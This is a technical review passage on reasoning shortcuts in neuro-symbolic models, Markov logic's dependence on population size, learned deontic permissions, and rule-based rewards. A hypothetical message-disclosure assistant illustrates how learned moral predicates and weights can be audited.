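In the driving example, engineers wrote the rules. A learner that also fits its own rules has more ways to go wrong. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, analyse this case, starting with a definition of success. Let *g* be the true concept values in a case, α the map from true values to the values that the network assigns, β the learned rules and β* the correct ones. The system has the *intended semantics* if

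$$\alpha(g) = \psi(Pg), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P^{-1}\psi^{-1}(c)\big),$$

where *P* may reorder the concepts and ψ may recode the values of each concept, as long as the recoding is reversible. The learned rules undo both changes, so β(α(*g*)) = β*(*g*) in every possible case. A network may therefore learn "keeps a confidence" where the designer expected "breaks a confidence", provided that the learned rules reverse it too. But no learned concept may blend two true ones, and the rules must be right even for combinations that never occurred in training. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a system that fits the training labels as well as possible without meeting this definition.

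Under the definition, a system can have the intended semantics even if its predicates' names are swapped. For example, the predicate displayed as "causes harm" could track broken promises and the one displayed as "breaks a promise" could track harm, provided the rules are swapped to match. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore match learned concepts to labelled ones after training, and an auditor would have to do the same before interpreting any weights.

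In their main example, the task is to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data includes even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. The intended solution is to read both digits and add them. A system can instead record only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), and subtract the second value from the first.

| Digits | Correct answer | Learned concepts | First minus second |
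|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | Even | 0, 0 | 0, read as even |
| 3 and 7 | Even | 1, 1 | 0, read as even |
| 3 and 8 | Odd | 1, 0 | 1, read as odd |
| 8 and 3 (not in training) | Odd | 0, 1 | −1, wrong |

Together, the wrong concepts and the wrong rule produce the right answer on every training example. The shortcut is also simpler than the intended solution, and training tends to lead to simple solutions.

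Bortolotti and colleagues count the shortcuts in a task by finding every pairing of a concept map and a set of rules that labels all training cases correctly, then subtracting the pairings with the intended semantics. In a version of the odd-or-even task with a handful of digits, there are 63 shortcuts if the correct rules are fixed in advance and about 111,000 if the system learns the rules as well. Most of the 111,000 differ only in how the rules treat concept values that the network never produces, and about 127 remain once these duplicates are merged. So learning the rules roughly doubles the number of distinct shortcuts. In the largest version they counted, it multiplies the number by 16, from about 262,000 to 4.2 million.

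They also prove a condition under which the meanings are identifiable. If the count is zero, every system that fits the data as well as possible has the intended semantics. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The input determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The rule layer never becomes more confident by splitting probability between two combinations of concepts that lead to different decisions.

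The last assumption holds for many common designs, but the first two are doubtful for morality. Readers often can't tell from a message whether somebody agreed to share it, and two raters who accept the same facts can still reach different verdicts.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues then trained several systems on three tasks without concept labels. The first was adding two digits, which provably has no shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately. The second was odd-or-even, this time with all kinds of pairs in training. The third was classifying computer-generated scenes by rules such as "contains a large cube and a large cylinder". The table shows average F1 scores over five runs for DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules, and for a concept bottleneck model, which had to learn them. The researchers scored the learned rules by applying them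 to the true concept values.

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | Rules given |
| Sum of two digits | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | Rules given |
| Odd or even | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Scenes | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | Rules given |
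| Scenes | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

On the scenes, the concept bottleneck model answered almost perfectly, but its rules were useless when applied to the true concepts. DeepProbLog had the correct rules, but its concepts were still inaccurate.

Even the result for sums depends on a small extra training term that encourages the concept bottleneck model to use all its concept values. Without that term, the model still scored 0.98 on the answers, but its score fell to 0.74 on the concepts and 0.37 on the rules. The identifiability theorem covers only systems that reach the best possible fit, and a score of 0.98 doesn't guarantee that.

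In another experiment, the researchers left even–odd pairs out of the training data and added labels for the concepts, the rules or both. A rule label gives the correct answer for a known pair of concept values. The table shows F1 scores for the answers.

| Extra labels | Familiar kinds of pairs | Even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rules only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
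| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The system got nearly every even–odd pair wrong in the same way, so its score of 0.01 was far worse than guessing. Labelling every concept raised the score only to 0.40, because the rules could still be wrong for the missing combination. With both kinds of labels, the answers were good, but the learned rules scored only 0.69 on even–odd pairs and varied widely between runs.

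Three other remedies need no labels. One trains the system to reconstruct each image from its concepts, another encourages it to use all concept values equally often, and the third, contrastive learning, trains it to give distorted copies of an image the same concepts. On the odd-or-even task, none of them improved the concepts or the rules, even in combination. Contrastive learning did stop the network from merging different digits into one category, but the categories still didn't correspond to the right digits.

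### A hypothetical rule about harmful messages

All of this evidence comes from digits and shapes, but a moral rule could fail in the same way. Suppose an assistant that decides whether to send messages on a user's behalf has learned the rule "Do not send a message that causes harm, unless the person affected has agreed." A committee would probably approve this rule. But suppose also that every harmful message in the training data is angry, and that the only people who agreed to anything hurtful were friends trading insults with laughing emojis. The network has learned to treat anger as harm and laughing emojis as agreement.

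| Message | "Causes harm" | "Has agreed" | Assistant | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry threat (in training) | True | False | Withholds | Withhold |
| Polite reminder (in training) | False | False | Sends | Send |
| Agreed insult with an emoji (in training) | True | True | Sends | Send |
| Calm note giving a stalker someone's address | False | False | Sends | Withhold |
| Angry complaint about broken heating | True | False | Withholds | Send |
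| Threat with a laughing emoji | True | True | Sends | Withhold |

All three training decisions are right and all three new ones are wrong. Rewording the rule would not help, because the rule is fine.

### Labelling the predicates

The most direct remedy is to have people label the predicates as well as the decisions. With ten predicates and 5,000 cases, that takes 50,000 extra judgements, and raters who disagree about whether to send a message may also disagree about whether it causes harm. The even–odd experiment also shows that concept labels determine what the predicates mean but not how the rules combine them.

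Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, tested a version that needs much less labelling, with one labelled example per concept. Their system, Soft-PNet, represents images as points in a space and averages altered copies of each labelled example to get a prototype. The closer a new image is to a concept's prototype, the more probable the system considers that concept. If two digit images are labelled only with their sum, 10, nine pairs of digits fit the label, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. The system gives most weight to the pairs that match the prototypes and trains the network towards them.

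On pairs of digits labelled only with their sum, Soft-PNet read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method without labelled examples. An existing prototype method with a different training loss reached 85%, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the labelled examples. On small sudoku boards, removing the prototypes from Soft-PNet reduced its F1 score for recognising valid boards from 0.88 to 0.32.

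One example may be enough for the digit seven because most sevens look alike. Harmful messages have much less in common on the surface. If the one labelled example of harm is an angry threat, the complaint about the heating may be closer to it than the calm note to the stalker. A moral predicate would probably need many examples, chosen to differ in everything except the harm.

### Cases that separate the meanings

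Designers can also keep labelling only decisions but add cases where the intended meaning and the shortcut lead to different decisions, such as the calm note and the angry complaint. But somebody has to suspect the shortcut first, or find cases varied enough to expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. Reusing a predicate in several tasks helps in a similar way, because a meaning that fits one task by accident is less likely to fit them all.

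*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) measures how much such cases help. It starts with four sums of handwritten digits: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The last two also come out right if the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The paper then adds 0 + 2 = 2 and, in the fullest version, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table shows the share of digits that each system, including the paper's own matrix-based method, read correctly.

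| System | 4 sums | 5 sums | 7 sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-based method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Logically, the fifth sum is enough to rule out the shortcut. The first sum determines 0, so 0 + 2 = 2 determines 2, and the other sums then determine 3 and 4. Yet with five sums, the matrix-based method still misread almost a third of the digits, and two systems never improved. Data that rule out a shortcut in principle may fail to remove it in practice, so a designer who adds contrasting cases has to test the predicates again after retraining. The ranking of the systems may not carry over to other tasks, since in Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments DeepProbLog learned the digits almost perfectly from ordinary addition.

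### Adding logical constraints

Adding rules can also narrow down what the predicates mean. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a program to search for every assignment of concepts to network outputs that satisfies all the constraints. If the intended assignment is the only one that does, the constraints fix the meanings. The analysis takes the rules as given, so it doesn't cover joint shortcuts.

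In one of their examples, four outputs each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments of digits to outputs satisfy these constraints. Asking a person what the first output means leaves two assignments, and a second question identifies the correct one. In general, with *r* concepts and *k* + 1 assignments that satisfy the constraints, finding the correct one takes at least log<sub>*r*</sub>(*k* + 1) questions, rounded up. In the worst case, it takes one question for every output on which the assignments disagree.

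A quick first check is to swap two concepts at a time. If every rule treats "causes harm" and "breaks a promise" identically, swapping them changes no decision, so the rules don't determine which is which. Takemura and colleagues prove that if constraints fix the concepts' meanings, every such swap must break at least one constraint, but this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but shifting all three by one doesn't.

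They also prove that checking for a unique assignment is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of constraints. In practice, their program took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 alternatives. Repairing the constraints was harder. The repair program adds statements that fix the meaning of one output at a time, which amounts to asking a person for a label. The four tasks involving digits needed one or two such statements. A driving task with 21 outputs needed 21, and neither repair strategy worked on another driving task. Takemura and colleagues gave the program only two to eight invented examples for each non-digit task, so a full training set might leave fewer meanings to fix by hand.

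A constraint can also make a predicate worse, because a network may satisfy the constraint by never predicting that its condition is true. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and added a constraint that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. A network trained with Semantic Loss learned never to classify the rotated sixes as 9s, so it always satisfied the constraint but recognised none of the sixes. An assistant could satisfy "if a message causes harm, the person affected has agreed" in the same way, by never detecting harm.

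The matrix-based method did much better on this test and recognised 92% of the sixes. It gives each logical statement its own network output and adds a statement *z*, "a constraint is broken", which training pushes towards 0. For the constraint on harmful messages, with soft truth values *h* for harm and *a* for agreement, the formula is

$$z = \max(0,\; h - a).$$

If *h* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.2, then *z* is 0.7 and the loss is −log(0.3) = 1.20. Gradient descent can reduce this loss equally fast by raising *a* or lowering *h*, so the formula alone doesn't stop the network from ignoring harm. Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's ability to recognise sixes to the one-to-one link between outputs and statements. But NeurASP has that link too and recognised no sixes, so they conclude that the training procedure also matters. On a second set of handwritten digits, their method recognised only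 42% of the sixes.

### Human correction

A concept bottleneck also lets people correct individual predicates. A reviewer can change "causes harm" from false to true for the note to the stalker and see whether the decision changes. The correction fixes that case, but the predicate itself improves only if developers collect corrections and retrain on them. Bortolotti and colleagues leave interaction with human experts to future work, so their experiments don't show how many corrections it would take to remove a joint shortcut.

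Finding the errors takes the most work. Reviewers usually look at decisions that somebody has complained about, but a shortcut produces correct decisions on familiar cases, so they would have to check the predicate values behind decisions that look right. If a predicate is wrong in 2% of cases, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if anger and harm always coincide in the cases people review, no sample of those cases will show which one the predicate is detecting.

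### Label leakage

Some systems appear to learn both predicates and rules from raw data when people have supplied the predicates. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, call this explicit label leakage. Evans and Grefenstette's learner, for instance, used a pre-trained network to turn images into symbols before rule learning. Leakage isn't a fault in a finished product, since supplying labels is one remedy for shortcuts, but it makes an experiment misleading as evidence that a system can find meaningful predicates by itself. The same question would arise for a moral learner that gets its predicates from a language model.

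(*Concept leakage* is a different problem, in which a concept's soft value carries extra information about the answer. Galván-López and colleagues note that concept bottleneck models are prone to it when concept labels are scarce.)

Gao and colleagues avoid label leakage by grouping similar pieces of data. Their system, NeurRL, cuts a sequence such as a heartbeat recording into short pieces, sorts the pieces into clusters and learns rules about which cluster appears where. The training loss covers both the clusters and the rules, so they are learned together. On 13 sets of sequences, the trained network averaged 89.1% accuracy and the extracted rules 84.2%.

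The drawback is that the predicates have no names. One rule assigns a heartbeat recording to the positive class if pattern 2 appears in region 1 and pattern 1 in region 2. The researchers could interpret this as a fall followed by a rise by looking at the highlighted stretches. When the rule applied, it was right 83% of the time. A moral system built this way might learn to withhold a message if pattern 2 appears in its opening lines. Anyone who named that pattern "hostile" after reading a few examples would be guessing, and the guess would need the same checks as a predicate named in advance.

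## Testing the learned rules on cases unlike the training data

Suppose a company trains the disclosure assistant on quarrels among friends and then installs it in a clinic. The weights stay the same, but the new cases can differ from the training cases in four ways, and someone reading the weights could notice only some of these differences.

| What changes | Example in the clinic | Could a reader notice it from the weights? |
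|---|---|---|
| How often considerations occur together | Telling a specialist breaks a confidence but leaves the patient's trust intact | Only from the range of weights over repeated training runs |
| How a predicate appears in the input | Patients confide through forms and test results, and nobody writes "secret" | No |
| Which considerations matter | It matters whether the patient is able to make decisions, and no predicate records this | Yes, if the reader knows enough about clinics to miss it |
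| The norm itself | A confidence should count for more with a doctor than with a friend | Yes, if somebody has stated how much it should count |

If people confide differently in clinical text than in quarrels, the weights won't show it, because a weight multiplies whatever value the predicate produces, right or wrong. The auditor has to test the predicates on clinical text, since any amount of testing on quarrels can miss a joint reasoning shortcut, in which wrong predicates and wrong rules together produce correct answers.

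### Familiar considerations in new combinations

In the assistant with three predicates, "breaks a confidence" and "damages trust" always coincided in the data, so the data determined only their total weight, 1.5. The table shows the predictions of three ways to split that total, all of which fit the data equally well, for cases where only one of the two predicates holds.

| Weights (confidence, trust) | Prevents harm, breaks a confidence, trust intact | The same, with harm at 0.5 | Prevents harm, damages trust, no confidence |
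|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0 and 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

All three assistants lean towards disclosure when it fully prevents the harm, though with very different confidence. When it only half prevents the harm, the first assistant stays silent and the other two disclose. Testing on a randomly held-out tenth of the quarrels would not have distinguished the assistants, because the two predicates coincide in those quarrels too.

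Even when the data determine every weight, the weights can depend on how often each kind of case appears in training. Suppose no predicate records whether secrecy protects an abuser. With nothing else at stake, raters disclose 18% of ordinary secrets and 73% of secrets that protect an abuser. If a tenth of the training secrets protect an abuser, raters disclose 24% overall and training gives "breaks a confidence" a weight of 1.17 against disclosure. If half of them do, the weight drops to 0.17. An auditor comparing the two systems might conclude that the second system's raters cared less about confidences, when both groups of raters held the same views but had seen a different mix of secrets.

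### When the number of people changes

Markov logic adds a rule's weight once for every instance of the rule, so its predictions can change with the size of a group even if nothing else does. Poole, Buchman and colleagues, in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*, analyse a simple model in which one decision depends on a property of each person in a population. If the model has observed that property for everybody, the probability of the decision is

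$$P = \sigma(\alpha_0 + n_F\,\alpha_1 + n_T\,\alpha_2),$$

where $n_T$ people have the property and $n_F$ do not.

Suppose the assistant must decide whether to tell a group something one member confided. It starts with a weight of 1.0 in favour of disclosure, adds 0.5 for each member who wants to know, and subtracts 1.0 for each member who objects. (The numbers are invented.) The share of objectors is 40% throughout the table.

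| Group size | Want to know | Object | Score | Probability of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | −4.0 | 0.02 |

An assistant that learned these weights from groups of five would almost never disclose anything to a group of 50 with the same division of opinion. In large groups, a few more objectors can also sharply change the probability of disclosure. Among 500 people, it is 0.97 with 165 objectors and 0.02 with 170. Poole and colleagues describe similar jumps when a weight changes slightly and compare them to phase transitions in physics.

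Larger training groups would not solve the problem. *Understanding Domain-Size Generalization in Markov Logic Networks* (Chen, Weitkämper and Malhotra, 2024) explains that most models of this kind have no single set of true weights for every population size, so the estimates have nothing to converge to as the data grow. *Inference, Learning, and Population Size* (Jaeger and Schulte, 2018) identifies forms of rule that guarantee a model is projective, meaning its predictions don't depend on population size, but the conditions are restrictive. In Markov logic, one such form requires every predicate in a rule to mention the same people. "If Anna confides in Ben, Ben doesn't tell Carl" breaks that condition, as would most rules about secrets.

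Even a very large weight may not ensure that everybody obeys a rule in a large population. Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, studies a rule that nobody is connected to every member of a given group of two or more others. In a population of fixed size, raising the weight brings the probability that everybody obeys the rule as close to 1 as one likes, but for any fixed weight, that probability falls to 0 as the population grows. Perfect compliance is a strict standard, but it is the one people usually have in mind for a prohibition. More encouragingly, Koponen also shows that the weights do determine how large populations behave in models with a single property and no relations between people.

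The size problem also makes weights harder to identify. Jain, Barthels and Beetz give an example in *Adaptive Markov Logic Networks* involving students and courses. A designer can add any number δ to the weight for being a bachelor's student. Four other rules cover every combination of a bachelor's student and a course, and exactly one of them holds for each course. Subtracting δ divided by the number of courses from each of the four weights therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. With ten courses and δ = 1, the net change is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. At a university with 50 courses, the same weights give a net change of 1 − 50 × 0.1 = −4, which divides the odds that a student is on the bachelor's programme by about 55. Two sets of weights that no test could distinguish at the first university would therefore make very different predictions at the second.

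Researchers have proposed several corrections:

- **Learn how each weight varies with size.** Jain and colleagues train on several databases of different sizes and fit each weight as a function of size. Somebody therefore has to collect groups of different sizes.
- **Divide each weight by the number of connections.** Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, count how many instances of a rule can affect each statement in it, and divide the weight by the largest count. They trained on simulated populations of 20 to 100 friends and smokers and tested on 50 to 1,000. Accuracy fell drastically in the larger populations for ordinary Markov logic and for the method of Jain and colleagues, and much less for theirs.
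- **Keep the weights close together.** Chen and colleagues prove that the mismatch between population sizes is bounded by the spread between the largest and smallest weights that the rules induce. Penalties on large weights reduce this spread, and on four datasets controlling it improved predictions for larger populations.

In the group example, the second correction replaces the per-person weights with 2.5/*n* and 5/*n*, where *n* is the group size. A group with 40% objectors then gives 0.62 regardless of its size.

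Dividing the weights doesn't always work. *Domain-Size Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) found that as a population grows, probabilities may settle at a constant unrelated to the weights instead of going to 0 or 1. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (Weitkämper, 2025) proves that this can happen even after the weights are divided. Take the single rule "if the information is confidential, each member keeps quiet". In ordinary Markov logic, a larger group gives more chances for somebody to break the rule, so the probability that the information is confidential keeps falling as the group grows. Each member's probability of keeping quiet then approaches one half, whatever the weight. Dividing the weight by the group size leaves the rule with almost no effect on any one member, so that probability again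 approaches one half.

No single divisor suits both confidentiality and the members, because confidentiality is connected to every member while each member is connected only to confidentiality. Weitkämper instead proposes a directed model, in which some statements depend on others but not the reverse. Each weight can then be scaled for the one statement it affects, and Weitkämper gives an algorithm for computing what happens in very large populations. However, a directed model has no obvious way to express mutual influence, such as members who keep quiet because the others do.

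Whether to scale the weights is also a moral choice. Dividing them by group size makes the decision depend on the proportion of people affected; without scaling, it depends on the number. Weitkämper advises choosing according to what the model is for, and allows a mixture of the two. For the assistant, using the proportion seems reasonable for objections to an announcement, since a group of 500 with 200 objectors is about as divided as a group of five with two. It seems wrong for harm, because a danger to 500 people is worse than a danger to five. An auditor would need to know which option the designer chose for each rule.

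### Learning what is permitted

The weights discussed so far make an action more or less probable, but norms often concern what somebody must or may do. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, defines both in terms of possible next situations. An action is obligatory if it happens in every permitted next situation, and permitted if it happens in at least one. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) makes these definitions trainable by replacing the list of permitted situations with a learned matrix. Each entry $A(s,s')$ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which situation $s'$ may follow situation $s$.

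For a statement φ, such as "the car obeys the red light", the degree of obligation is

$$\text{Obligatory}(\varphi)(s) = \operatorname{smin}_{s'}\big(1 - A(s,s') + \varphi(s')\big),$$

cut off below 0 and above 1. Here smin is a smooth version of the minimum. The degree of permission is a smooth maximum of $A(s,s') + \varphi(s') - 1$.

Sulc's small example is a car waiting at a red light. Waiting longer is permitted to degree 1.0, driving off after the light turns green to 0.9, and driving through on red to 0.6. The first two obey the rule and the third breaks it, so the three terms are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and the obligation to stop at red holds only to degree 0.40. The loss is the remaining 0.60, which training reduces by lowering the permission to drive through on red to about 0.03, while driving off on green stays permitted.

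Training could also have satisfied the rule by forbidding everything, because any obligation holds trivially if no next situation is permitted. Sulc therefore requires that some move always be permitted.

### The traffic experiment

The full experiment has 384 situations at a pedestrian crossing. They combine the car's position, the light's colour, whether an emergency vehicle is present, the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the type of vehicle. In each, the car can stay or move forward. A hidden norm determines which moves are permitted. A car may always wait at the stop line, but it may enter the crossing only when the light is green, no pedestrian is closer than three metres and no emergency vehicle is present. It must not stop on the crossing.

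The models were not given this norm. They learned from about 1,570 moves by 300 simulated drivers who all complied with it. In the simulation, pedestrians crossed only on red and drivers never hesitated at green, so the training data contained no green light with a pedestrian closer than three metres, and about 81 of the 216 relevant situations never occurred. An expert supplied one written rule, never to be on the crossing with a pedestrian on it. The rule is correct but incomplete, since it does not cover a pedestrian one or two metres away.

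The test used 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm, and pedestrians now also stood near the crossing on green. In the terms of the clinic example, familiar considerations occurred in a new combination. Sulc compared four models:

- A **lookup** permits only moves that appeared in the data.
- A neural network learns from the **data only**.
- The same network has the **rule as a filter**, which forbids the moves that the rule covers after training.
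- The **modal model** trains on the data, the rule and the requirement that some move is always permitted.

All four models flagged the violations in cases near the training data. The table shows their results on cases further from it, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen violator as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant driver.

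| Model | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crossing | Violations flagged, pedestrian at 1–2 m | Compliant waits flagged | Compliant drivers flagged | Violator ranked above compliant driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0.61 |
| Data only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% | 0.90 |
| Rule as filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% | 0.93 |
| Modal model | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% | 0.95 |

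The network trained on data alone never flagged a car for driving at a pedestrian on a green light, because green had always meant go in its training data. It still scored 0.90 in the last column, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have missed the most dangerous failure in the experiment. The lookup flagged every violation because it treated every unfamiliar case as forbidden, but this meant it also flagged most of the compliant drivers.

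As a filter, the written rule fixed exactly the cases it described. In the modal model, it also affected neighbouring cases, and the permission to enter with a pedestrian one metre away fell to about 0.5. The model caught 29% of these violations on average, but the share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so a written rule can't be relied on to spread to cases it doesn't mention.

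The modal model's better treatment of waiting drivers depended on both the rule and the requirement that some move be permitted. If the rule forbids entering and some move must be permitted, the car may wait, even though no driver in the data waited at green. The filter had no such requirement and left the car without a permitted move. When Sulc combined the two by adding the requirement to the loss, training made the forbidden move permissible again in three of the five runs. The final model avoids this by blocking the forbidden moves.

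None of the models learned that a driver may wait at a green light when a pedestrian is farther away. The norm allows this, but no driver in the training data did it and nothing in the rule implies it. A model that learns moral rules could make the same mistake. If every employee in its data reported a colleague's error, it might classify keeping quiet as forbidden even though reporting was optional.

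An auditor could read the learned matrix entry by entry, but a high entry can mean either that training cases tested a permission and none conflicted with it, or that no case tested it and the entry kept its starting value. A published matrix should therefore give the number of training cases behind each entry.

### When rules help on new cases

Traffic is a favourable example because the expert's rule was true and the simulation continued to follow it. Other structured tasks show similar gains, including longer sums and taller Towers of Hanoi. Marra and colleagues report that Neural Logic Machines, which build logical rules into the layers of a neural network, learned to sort and to reason about graphs from small examples and then handled larger ones.

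Sulc's experiment with stories about who believes what is further evidence. The model learned only from questions such as "Where does Anne think the ball is?" It then correctly answered 79% of questions nested four deep, about what Anne thinks Bob thinks somebody else thinks, compared with 38% for the same network without the logical structure. The logic supplied the step from one level of belief to the next, so the network didn't need examples of it.

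Markov logic also uses explicit rules, but it can fail in large populations because a larger population adds up more copies of the same weight, and the total no longer means what it meant in training. A longer sum avoids this problem because it only applies the same rule more times. Readable rules therefore don't guarantee that a system will cope with larger cases.

Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can degrade performance, and that the benefit of rules on unfamiliar cases depends on whether the knowledge they encode still holds. Sulc adds that the training loss does not reveal a wrong rule, because training fits the system to whatever rules it is given.

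Another of Sulc's experiments shows how a wrong assumption can hide a problem. Four robots watch different shelves in a warehouse and report what they know about the boxes on them, and a model learns which arrangements each robot cannot tell apart. With reports from only a tenth of the arrangements, adding general axioms about knowledge raised accuracy on the rest from 21% to 91%. One axiom is that whatever a robot knows is true. Sulc then gave one robot a faulty camera that always showed a box on shelf 7. Without the axioms, the learned model of that robot satisfied the truth axiom only to 0.48, which exposed the fault. Adding the axioms as penalties raised the figure to 0.98 and hid the fault, apart from a slightly worse fit to the robot's own reports.

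The designer of a moral model could hide a problem in the same way by requiring that "breaks a confidence" never count in favour of disclosure. This constraint is sensible for ordinary secrets and would help a learner with little data. But if most of the secrets in the clinic protected abusers, the constraint would hold the weight at zero, and an auditor would think that breaking a confidence was unimportant when it actually favoured disclosure. Designers can reduce this risk by also training a version without the constraint and comparing the two.

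Explicit rules help most when familiar considerations occur in new combinations. They help with a new consideration only if somebody writes a rule about it. When the norm has changed, correctly learned rules make things worse, because the system consistently applies the old norm in the new setting.

### A test plan

An auditor should first withhold whole combinations of predicates from training. Three true-or-false predicates allow eight combinations, but if "breaks a confidence" and "damages trust" always coincide, the data contain at most four. The designer can remove every case of one combination found in the data, retrain the system and see how well it judges the removed cases. If a combination never occurs, people have to write new cases and collect verdicts on them. Where rules cover groups, the same approach works for group size, for instance training on groups of up to ten and testing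 on groups of 100. Poole and colleagues also recommend plotting how the observed probabilities depend on population size before choosing a model, since some models cannot reproduce the curve whatever their weights.

Contrasts test the weights one at a time by showing raters two versions of a case that differ in a single predicate. For example, both versions might involve a preventable harm and intact trust, but only one a broken confidence. If 88% favour disclosure without the broken confidence and 62% with it, the log odds have fallen by 1.5, which supports a confidence weight of 1.5 and a trust weight of zero. If the second figure is 78%, an even split between the two weights is closer to the truth. About 200 independent verdicts on the version with the broken confidence would distinguish the three splits, because the margin of error would be at most seven percentage points. The verdicts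 should cover many stories, so that the result doesn't depend on the details of one. A second set of contrasts should change only the wording and keep the facts fixed, so no predicate should change its value.

The assistant also needs a way to *abstain*. If none of its predicates applies, its score is zero and its probability of disclosure is 0.50. It gives the same probability when a harm of 0.75 exactly balances a broken confidence. Somebody should look at what the rules have missed in the first case, whereas the second is a conflict between considerations that the rules cover. The separate contributions distinguish the two cases, since they are all zero in the first and +1.5 and −1.5 in the second. The assistant should abstain when every contribution is close to zero, or when retrained versions disagree about the decision, as they do for the half-prevented harm that gave 0.38, 0.56 and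 0.73.

Tests should also check whether a system abstains when it should. Sulc built a system that accepts a change to a computer program if its reviewers' reports leave "correct" as the only possibility, rejects it if only bugs remain possible, and otherwise asks another reviewer. It judged 86.7% of changes to unfamiliar functions correctly, compared with 93.6% for accepting every change that passed the automatic tests. The system had treated rare events as impossible. If a reviewer raised a certain false alarm on 9% of correct changes, a single such alarm permanently ruled out "correct", and the system stopped asking other reviewers too soon.

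No threshold will detect a missing consideration if the other predicates are active. If a patient is unable to make decisions and the assistant has no predicate for that, it may still detect a serious harm and a breach of confidence, and answer instead of abstaining. People who know the clinic have to review the list of predicates before the system is used there. They also have to decide what happens when the assistant abstains, because staying silent while it waits for a human keeps the information confidential in the meantime.

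## Using readable weights to train language models

A company could also use the disclosure assistant's weights to train a language model. The model would write replies, and the company would score each one with the weighted formula and train the model towards replies that score well. After training, the model would answer users without the formula, so the weights would influence its decisions only through what it learned in training.

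Designs of this kind usually have three parts. People or a language model write a list of rubric items, each describing one behaviour, such as giving excessively harsh feedback. A grader, also a language model, reads a prompt and an answer and scores each item separately. A readable formula then combines the scores into a reward. In most systems this formula is a weighted sum or a fixed set of rules. These systems are not differentiable logic learners, because training doesn't discover which conditions to join with AND or OR, and no rule uses another rule's conclusion. They are still relevant to whether moral weights can be audited, because the disclosure example also uses a weighted sum of named considerations, and because their rubric items concern honesty, harm and fairness, unlike nearly all the tasks given to logic learners.

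### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Human ratings can be a poor way to teach safety. When OpenAI's raters ranked answers to messages about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) replaced the safety ratings with simple propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

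The system also combines propositions into classes. In a simplified version, an ideal refusal apologises and declines, isn't judgmental and doesn't comply with the request. If the grader gives these conditions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the system multiplies them to get 0.68, then normalises the result across the classes. Multiplying probabilities is the product version of AND, so the design contains a little soft logic, although people wrote the rules and training fits only the weights. A proposition can affect the reward through its own weight and through the weight of a class, so an auditor has to look at both.

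The total reward for an answer *c* to a prompt *p* is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where the features $\phi_i$ are the probabilities of propositions and classes. There are 18 to 23 of them, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy. The first term is an ordinary opaque preference model trained on helpfulness. An auditor can therefore read the safety weights without being able to tell when a high helpfulness score will outweigh them.

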